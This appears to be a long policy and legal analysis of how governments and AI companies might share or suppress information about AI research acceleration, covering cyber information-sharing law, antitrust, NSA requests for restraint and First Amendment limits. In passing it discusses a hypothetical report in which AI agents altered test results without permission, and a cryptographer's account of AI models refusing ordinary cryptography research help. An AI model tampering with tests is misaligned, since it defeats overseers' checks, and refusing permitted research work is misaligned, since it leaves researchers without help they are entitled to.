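- Agencies must withhold it from FOIA requesters, and U.S. Code provisions preserve any trade secret protection it already had.
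- Governments generally can't use it to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it, though it can inform cybersecurity rules.

Nobody has to share anything or act on a warning. The U.S. Code also leaves whistleblower protections intact.

An older program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, dates from 2002. It covers security information about critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security and ask it to protect. Officials can't release the information under FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it risks a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. As with CUI, the company can still do what it likes with its own copy.

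The 2015 act is in force in early December 2026 but close to expiring. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that it lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension through September. Another stopgap extends it until December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that a House spending bill introduced on December 8 would extend it again.

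A ten-year renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Michael Daniel, who runs a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing so far (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting, which could also be a problem for a new center for AI companies.

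### What two sharing systems achieved

The federal government runs its own sharing system, Automated Indicator Sharing, under the 2015 act. Participants connect their security equipment to a government server, which sends them indicators such as the address of a malicious website. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that most of the indicators come from government agencies.

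The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the system repeatedly. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
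| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In a 2024 report, the inspector general blamed much of the collapse in volume on one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. The report also found that officials had no strategy for recruiting participants and had paused their outreach in May 2022 without explanation, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. One major organization learned of the system only through its own research.

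The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor. A private cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The volume nearly returned to its 2020 level with about a third as many participants, so the total is a poor measure of the system's health.

It is also weak evidence of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found that most indicators shared with federal participants lacked the context needed to act on them. For the inspector general's 2025 report, investigators approached 135 participants, and only 10 gave feedback. Those 10 found the system useful, but participants with a low opinion of it may not have responded.

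FS-ISAC is harder to judge because it is a private body, so inspectors general don't audit it as they do the federal system. They do audit the Treasury Department, which shares threat information with financial companies. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) found the department's sharing in 2023 and 2024 adequate, despite some reported difficulties in receiving information. Over those two years, one Treasury office issued 118 circulars, notices and reports and held monthly briefings, and the automated system handled more than 11 million items.

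The financial sector's approach looks like the better model for AI. Frontier developers would have only a few warnings to send each year, and each would need an analyst to explain it. Software can't act on a report that research speed doubled in a quarter the way a firewall automatically blocks a malicious address.

### Channels for AI companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats with critical infrastructure companies. The June 2026 executive order on AI doesn't mention it. Instead, the White House told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real,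 decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. Its work overlaps with part of the AI-ISAC's intended role, but it is under a different department and focuses more narrowly on software.

AI companies also have a private arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The last category comes closest to an acceleration warning. A developer could use it to report that a new model can do AI research by itself, but could do so without revealing how much faster its own researchers were working.

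*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center, where government and industry would combine what they know. Hersman describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game", where the two sides had no shared facts and made up rules as they went. She expects the next crisis to involve biology, where companies and the government have no established channel and much of the relevant intelligence is classified. Several research organizations made similar proposals in 2026, so policy researchers still saw a gap a year after the Action Plan.

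Hersman is mainly concerned with people who might misuse a model. Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards would be natural to share through such a center, because other developers could test their own models for the same weakness. An acceleration warning, however, needn't involve any attacker or misuse.

### Sending the example report through a sharing center

Entry D fits the existing system reasonably well. The U.S. Code counts "anomalous activity that appears to indicate the existence of a security vulnerability" as a cyber threat indicator. An agent that altered test results without permission may have exploited such a vulnerability, so the developer could probably describe the method to other companies with the act's full protection. The law would be clearer if Congress updated the definitions, which don't specifically address AI. Daniel thinks they already cover much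 of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks.

Entry B, that 60% of experiments run without human review, is doubtful. A vulnerability can be a weakness in a "process, or procedure", so the lack of review might qualify if the reviews were meant to stop unauthorized tampering, but not if they were meant to catch bad science. Entry C, the new training method, is just a trade secret, and no company would send it to its rivals.

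Entry A falls outside the act. An indicator must describe a threat to a computer system or a weakness in one, and a threat is an action that might lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the system or its data. A company that speeds up its own research with its own computers hasn't done anything unauthorized. The 2002 program wouldn't help either, because it covers information about attacks on infrastructure and the ability to withstand them. A developer that told rivals about its speedup would therefore have no special protection from lawsuits. If it told an agency, only FOIA's ordinary exemptions could keep the message from being released.

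Even if Congress fixed the definitions, a warning about acceleration would give other developers little to act on. A bank that learns of a new attack can block it, and a company that learns of a software flaw can install a patch, but a developer that learns that a rival's research has doubled in speed has no similar fix. It could check whether its own agents have too much freedom, but it should be doing that anyway. The government could do more with the news, such as testing the rival's models sooner or revising its own emergency plans.

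Removing the sender's name from an alert wouldn't hide much in such a small group. If five frontier developers belong and one anonymously reports that its research speed has doubled, each of the others knows the report came from one of four companies. They could probably narrow it down by checking which had just released a strong model or bought a lot of chips.

Rivals that received the warning would also learn how far behind they were. If the sender's research speedup rose from 2.5 to 5, it would do 15 months' worth of unassisted research every three months. A rival still at 2.5 would do 7.5 months' worth, so it would fall another 7.5 months behind each quarter. The quickest way to catch up might be to let more experiments run without human review. CI-ISAC's rule against taking competitive advantage wouldn't prevent this, because the rival's managers couldn't forget the warning when they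 next decided how much review to do, and nobody could prove that it had influenced them.

The warning might not affect the race much. Developers already watch each other closely, hire each other's employees and may overestimate how fast their rivals are moving. Accurate information could calm some of them. But a channel that sends alerts only when research accelerates would mostly deliver alarming news, and silence would be reassuring only if members trusted one another to report honestly.

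Banks share information about threats because the same criminals may attack any of them, and one bank loses little by helping another stop an attack. AI developers are in a similar position with spies and hackers, but on research speed, each company worries largely about the others' progress.

### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, because companies can use shared information to fix prices or hold back output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission indicated that ordinary sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since such information is usually very technical and differs greatly from prices or business plans. A speedup figure is much closer to a business plan, because it is current, concerns one company, and helps rivals predict when that company's next product will arrive.

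The exemption in the 2015 act applies only to information and help related to cybersecurity threats, so it wouldn't cover entry A. The act also doesn't authorize exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning", so a developer that added "and we expect to double again by summer" to its warning would have an especially weak claim to the exemption.

A coordinated slowdown would carry even more antitrust risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

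Public statements of support for a slowdown are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a confidential channel could supply stronger evidence. If one developer reported a doubling and three others postponed training runs the following week, the subscribers' lawyers would want to see every message sent through the center. Even if each company had independently decided to be cautious, the companies would have to persuade a court of that.

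Guidance from the Justice Department would reduce the risk of a government case, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could give companies the kind of protection they have for sharing information about cyber threats. Such a law could be hard to pass, since most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption for AI, though they welcomed guidance.

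### When a warning channel might work

A sharing center could help with the collective action problem that keeps companies from disclosing their speedups. If every member reported on the same day, and the center kept each company's figures from the others, no company would have to disclose first. The companies could start without waiting for Congress to pass one of the reporting bills, and the center's analysts could ask follow-up questions that a regulator's form wouldn't include. If something went badly wrong, officials and companies would already know whom to call, which they didn't in June.

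To handle acceleration warnings, the center would have to send different information to different recipients. The government would get the speedup figures and an explanation of how each company measured them. Other developers would get only what they could use to protect themselves. If a company's research had doubled in speed because of a new system of agents, and those agents had found a way to alter test results, its rivals would learn how to detect the tampering but nothing about the speedup. This would also reduce the antitrust risk, because companies wouldn't be exchanging competitively sensitive information and each would set its own pace.

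The center would need its own staff, with limits on how soon they could work for a member after leaving. It would also need to set a threshold for alerting the government in advance, so that nobody had to decide during a crisis whether to report a doubling.

Getting companies to participate is probably the biggest difficulty. The company with the fastest research has the most to lose from a leak, and without its figures the center would miss the acceleration that matters most. The federal system lost most of its volume when one agency stopped contributing, and an AI center with five members would be at least as fragile. Officials could attract members by giving them intelligence about foreign spies, which several of the 2026 proposals recommend anyway. They could also withhold it from companies that refused to report, but companies would then have reason to question whether the channel was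 voluntary.

Members would also need legal protection that lasts longer than a few months at a time. A developer that reported to the center in November under the 2015 act couldn't be sure the same protection would cover its next report in the new year.

The public would need a way to tell whether the center was working. FOIA doesn't apply to a private body's records, and under protections like those in the 2015 act, requesters couldn't get the government's copies either. The center could publish how many members had reported each quarter and how many alerts it had sent, without naming anyone. If two of the five stopped reporting, the public would at least know the warnings had become less reliable.

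## Requests for restraint and secrecy orders, from 1970s cryptography to AI

A government can also ask people to stop publishing, or to stop the research itself. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, persuaded academic cryptographers to show it their papers. In 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on codebreaking. Unlike the earlier controls, a request like this could keep a company's own speedup figure secret immediately, without a new law or contract. But a company can refuse, at least in theory, and the public may never find out that officials asked.

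### The 1977 letter

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious research on cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information with codes. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned it into a practical system called RSA, which much of the internet still uses.

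In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published some of this research and was holding a symposium at Cornell that October. Meyer warned that the arms export rules covered technical information about encryption, so authors might break the law by sharing their papers with foreigners without a license. He wrote as an ordinary IEEE member and didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. Reporters soon found out, and the letter began to look like an official threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

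Meyer's letter had an effect even though he had no power to order anything and the government prosecuted nobody. He could point to a vague law with prison terms, and few researchers wanted to be the test case. The IEEE told authors that they were responsible for obeying export law. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper, which thousands of people had requested, while its lawyers studied the question. Hellman presented two graduate students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a long court case would harm a student's career more than a professor's.

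### George Davida's secrecy order

In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, sent a legally binding secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the order forbade him to disclose the invention. Violating the order carried a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

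The National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, had paid for Davida's work, and nobody had told him it was secret. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later admitted that the order had been a mistake. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order that spring for a voice scrambler they had developed privately, which stayed in force until October.

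### Voluntary review of papers

Inman still worried that open research could reveal the NSA's methods or lead foreign governments to adopt better codes. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. The group considered a legally binding system but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which would raise any objections and explain them as far as it could. An advisory committee could hear disputes, but the author would make the final decision.

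Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did harm, and that businesses and ordinary people needed the research to protect their data.

The scheme seems to have handled a couple of hundred papers during the 1980s, and the NSA asked for changes to only a few. The agency may have shown restraint, or researchers with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them. Some MIT researchers sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, so an objection would often have come too late to keep a result secret.

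Requests for restraint could easily fail, as one did in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented, was by then at Xerox and had designed new encryption methods. Xerox showed his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But other people already had copies, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who had made no such promise and posted it online.

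### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

Davida's order came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. For a private invention, the process goes like this:

1. The inventor applies for a patent. Patent Office staff check whether the subject might affect national security and, if so, let defense agencies inspect the application.
2. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor may not publish or disclose the invention without permission, and the office can't grant the patent.
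3. In peacetime the order lasts for up to a year. The agency can renew it every year, with no limit on the number of renewals, if it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.
4. The inventor can ask for permission to tell particular people, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
5. Once the office decides that it would otherwise have granted the patent, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the invention.

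If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. For example, if the agency thinks $4 million is fair, it can pay up to $3 million while the inventor argues in court that the loss was $10 million. The inventor must prove that loss, which can be hard for a product that nobody was allowed to sell.

The Patent Office had about 6,000 secrecy orders in force in the early 2020s. Most cover inventions the government paid for or partly owns. A minority, known as "John Doe" orders, cover inventions that private inventors developed with their own money, as the Seattle group did. The total has risen slowly because the office has usually issued more orders than it has lifted.

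The act applies only when there is a patent application, which limits its use for AI, even though it reaches a private company's own work and carries criminal penalties. The example report isn't a patent application, and entries A, B and D could never be the subject of one, because a measurement, such as a speedup of 2.5 times, isn't an invention. Entry C, the new training method, might qualify. If the developer applied for a patent on it, an order could cover the method and probably also the accompanying claim that it cuts compute by two thirds.

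However, a developer that wants to keep the method from its rivals has a good reason not to apply for a patent, because the Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months. The act therefore mostly affects people who were about to make an invention public. It does not apply to secrets that a company is already keeping, even if the company protects them poorly.

### What the AI companies found in 2026

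The 2026 dispute began with discoveries that no company had tried to patent. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that secure internet traffic. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. Organizations have to replace the affected systems with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

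*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, describes private conversations that had been going on since the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

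VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had agreed, but in the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources say that all three paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had more or less stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October.

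The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but didn't name the companies or the systems, so people who needed to fix their own systems had to look elsewhere for hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common types of public-key cryptography.

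### The rules the NSA was considering

According to Reuters, the NSA was also weighing more lasting restrictions and had shown its proposals to AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking findings.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptography.

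Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Requiring clearances would be a big change from the 1981 scheme, under which anyone could do the research and the government asked only to see the paper. The government often requires clearances for private employees doing sensitive government work, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Since clearances normally go to US citizens, the rule could also exclude many of the foreign researchers at AI companies.

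The NSA replied on December 8 in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. In the quoted statement, the NSA did not deny having asked for a halt to research on codebreaking, which a company could stop while still developing new models at full speed.

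The companies' statement of December 5 also leaves open whether they had stopped the research two months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and they justified this kind of testing by saying that it gives defenders time to act.

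### Whether a pause helps defenders

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had objected the day before the companies' statement. She supports holding back details of a discovery while people assess and fix the systems it threatens. She argues that slowing the research itself is different, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

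The disagreement is largely about how long it would take someone else to find the same weaknesses. If a foreign laboratory is a few months behind, a pause gives up most of the American researchers' advantage. If it is five years behind, a pause combined with good security might leave enough time to replace the old systems. Two American companies independently found weaknesses within a short period, which is some evidence for Goldwasser's side, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same ones. Both plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography by mid-2027, so even a fairly short delay could help them.

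OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that codebreaking is "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". But Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.

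Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that AI models have refused colleagues' requests for help with ordinary cryptography research, including work the same models would readily have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears the NSA could gain the control over academic research that it has sought for decades.

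In the 1980s, a professor who ignored the NSA's requests could keep working with a pencil and a computer. Today a few companies control the best tools, so a request to three of them can limit the work of thousands of researchers who never agreed to any restrictions and whom the NSA never had to contact.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government's voluntary program for testing new models is another arrangement of this kind, although the president set it up in a published order. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI, gave officials 60 days to set up the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework. In outline, the White House wanted the framework to work like this:

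1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting other officials.
2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

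If a developer planned to give a model to its first partners on September 1, the government could have it from August 2. The access comes with confidentiality, security and nondisclosure requirements, which, as worded in the order, seem meant mainly to protect the developer's model once officials have it. Depending on the framework's terms, they could also stop the developer from describing what officials found.

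The public can't read those terms. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that officials had finished the framework on time but wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, and the White House hadn't published the framework itself, although it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than smaller competitors or most outside researchers.

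Even the published order is ambiguous. Officials must share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination". In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets this to mean that the director decides when to share the results, and argues that open findings help other researchers. The phrase could instead mean only that the director decides which models are covered. Under either interpretation, a developer might not learn why its model crossed the threshold.

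The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that research centers that already do classified work for the Defense Department check the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Both changes seem sensible because neither would require officials to reveal the classified benchmarks.

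It is uncertain how voluntary the program is. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, but a company would have good reason to agree after the June export directive and the BIS head's warning about skipping voluntary tests. MIT's lawyers were in a similar position in 1977, except that this time the government had recently used its export-control power.

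The program wouldn't collect the example report in any case, because Section 3 covers what a model can do in cyberattacks and defense, not how fast a developer's research is going.

### Speed, notice and appeal

The main advantage of asking for restraint is speed. Civilian agencies have been waiting since January 2025 for a standard contract clause on CUI, while the NSA reportedly got three companies to halt a line of research within months. Officials also don't have to describe the sensitive subject in public, as BIS would have to if it added a training method to the control list. And they can easily drop a request if someone persuades them it was mistaken.

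The loss of formal safeguards is easiest to see beside the older systems.

| | Secrecy order | Voluntary review from 1981 | Reported 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Yes, in a statute | Yes, in the study group's report | None |
| Time limit | One year, renewable | None, but the author could publish anyway | Unknown |
| Way to object | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Advisory committee, under the group's plan | No formal route known |
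| Compensation | Yes, for proven losses | No | None known |
| Penalty | Up to two years in prison | None | None known, but officials have other powers over the companies |

Accounts of what happened in 2026 differ. Reuters described a request, while Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive to three companies and said it was unclear what legal authority the NSA had. That uncertainty makes a legal challenge difficult, because courts generally review an agency's final decisions, and a phone call asking for caution may not count as one. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to hold officials to the 30-day limit. A journalist could file a FOIA request for records of the conversations, but a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its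 activities, and a call may leave no record.

A request could cover all four entries in the example report, because the information needn't fit a definition of technology, belong to the government or appear in a patent application. If officials asked five frontier developers to stop publishing research speedups and all five agreed, Entry A would stay out of company blog posts. Few other people can measure these figures, so officials would have much less trouble than they had with the cryptographers. An employee who disagreed could still leak the number, as someone leaked Merkle's paper.

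Silence about a speedup would also have no obvious end. Officials can tell companies roughly how long to keep quiet about a codebreaking discovery, because most of the danger passes once people replace the old systems, leaving only the messages that spies have already collected. No such replacement would make a speedup less sensitive. If the figure later rose from 2.5 to 5, officials would probably consider it more sensitive, and the public would have more reason to want it. Readers might notice that companies had stopped publishing, but they couldn't tell whether the companies were protecting trade secrets, hiding bad news or following the NSA's request.

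Officials could keep most of the speed of informal requests and still leave a record. They could put each request in writing within a few days, give it an expiry date and send a copy to the congressional intelligence committees. The Patent Office publishes the number of secrecy orders in force without revealing the inventions they cover, and officials could do the same for these requests.

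## First Amendment limits on controlling privately generated information

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts often let the government stop people from disclosing secrets they learned by working for it or dealing with it, but are much less willing to do so for facts people found out themselves, such as a frontier developer's own speedup figure.

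Courts first decide how strictly to review a law that restricts speech. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is "content-based" and usually must pass strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work as well. A law that regulates speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial relationship to an important interest. A prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, also carries a heavy presumption of unconstitutionality.

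The amendment limits only the government. It doesn't stop a private company from firing an employee who talks.

### People who accepted secrecy in exchange for access

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. After leaving, he published a book about its work in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. Six Supreme Court justices still ruled against him in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), holding that he had breached a position of trust, so the government could take his profits from the book and make him submit future writings for review.

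The justices called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest, a much easier test to meet than strict scrutiny. They added in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees without any agreement. But if the agency objected to a passage and the author refused to cut it, the agency would have to ask a court for an injunction. The three dissenters thought the contract existed to protect secrets, and no secret had come out.

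Confidentiality duties on officials raise few constitutional problems. An official at CAISI who reads a developer's filing sees it only because of her job, so the government can require her to keep it confidential. An outside auditor who signs an agreement to get access to a government file is in a similar position.

*Snepp* is much less useful against the developer's own staff, who learned the speedup from their employer. Under the NSA's reported idea of requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work, a researcher who signed a government secrecy agreement would look more like Snepp. But Snepp received government secrets in return for his promise, while a mathematician who signed only to keep doing the same job would receive nothing except permission. A court might treat that arrangement as a government license to do research and talk about it.

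### People who owe the government no secrecy

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The newspaper hadn't created the information, but the case supplies the usual test for speakers who never promised the government anything. The government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

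Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined, not from the Court's short unsigned opinion. Lawyers have relied on them anyway, as Cindy Cohn did when she challenged the government's encryption rules in the 1990s.

In 1979, the government won a case of this kind against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine that planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that a nuclear war could end everything, including free speech. The case differed from the Pentagon Papers case in two ways that matter for AI. The article explained how a weapon worked instead of recounting history, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for an injunction.

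While the case was on appeal, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes it as the only case to apply the First Amendment directly to "born secret" nuclear research. One trial judge's order, which failed to keep the information secret, is a weak precedent for extending the "born secret" idea to AI.

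### The 1978 memorandum and its successors

The government's own lawyers doubted that it could require licenses for private cryptography research. The State Department's arms export rules, which Joseph Meyer had cited in his 1977 letter, required a license for sharing technical data with foreigners. In May 1978, a few weeks after George Davida received his secrecy order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent President Carter's science adviser a memorandum titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, which concluded that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas.

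The office thought the State Department might be able to save the licensing system by meeting two conditions, which it restated in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981):

1. The standards for granting a license had to be precise enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.
2. The government had to seek prompt court review whenever it blocked a communication, and the burden had to be on the government.

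The State Department instead proposed to narrow the list of activities that needed a license. The 1981 memorandum called this an improvement but found that the rules could still apply to a university lecturer or an engineer chatting with foreign friends at home.

The memorandum contrasted Edler Industries with a lecturer who merely knows that somebody might misuse the lecture. Edler, an American aerospace company, had helped a French firm with a manufacturing technique as part of a joint project, after the State Department refused a license. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that the government could control that kind of help, but it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the rules too broadly. The memorandum described the contrast between Edler and the lecturer as the difference between "conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing".

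Later that month, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same analysis to proposed changes to the Commerce Department's export rules. A summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* notes that a law punishing people after they speak could cover far more than a licensing system could. The office returned to the arms rules in its *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) and still found serious constitutional questions.

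These memoranda are advice to the executive branch, so courts don't have to follow them. But if officials tried to license AI research papers, a developer's lawyers could cite the government's own reasoning against them. Secrecy orders on inventions have been tested even less in court. A 1980 report to the U.S. Congress found that no court had ever considered whether they violate the First Amendment.

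### Bernstein, Junger and computer code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as both a paper and source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In December 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The Commerce Department had taken over the rules by the time the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the government's appeal. In 1999, a three-judge panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The majority didn't extend that reasoning to object code, which only a computer normally reads.

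The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed the encryption rules and the rehearing never took place as a result. Lawyers can still use the ruling's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a class. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back because the government had changed its export rules, and it didn't decide whether those rules were constitutional or how much the government can regulate source code.

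### Is technical detail speech or a tool?

The government's best argument for controlling technical information is that the government is regulating what the information does. In the 1990s the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing encryption source code printed in a book that anyone could already send abroad. The State Department refused, saying the software needed a license because it could encrypt communications, not because it might contain "information".

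Courts have often accepted a version of this argument. In 2008, for example, a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although the engineer argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher think the argument for allowing controls works especially well for model weights, because nobody discusses the billions of numbers individually. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and debate.

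Under this argument, a law against spreading entry C, the new training method, would target the method's effect, which is that anyone who follows the instructions gets a cheaper model, whether or not they agree with the author. A court should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, and national security is easily important enough to satisfy it.

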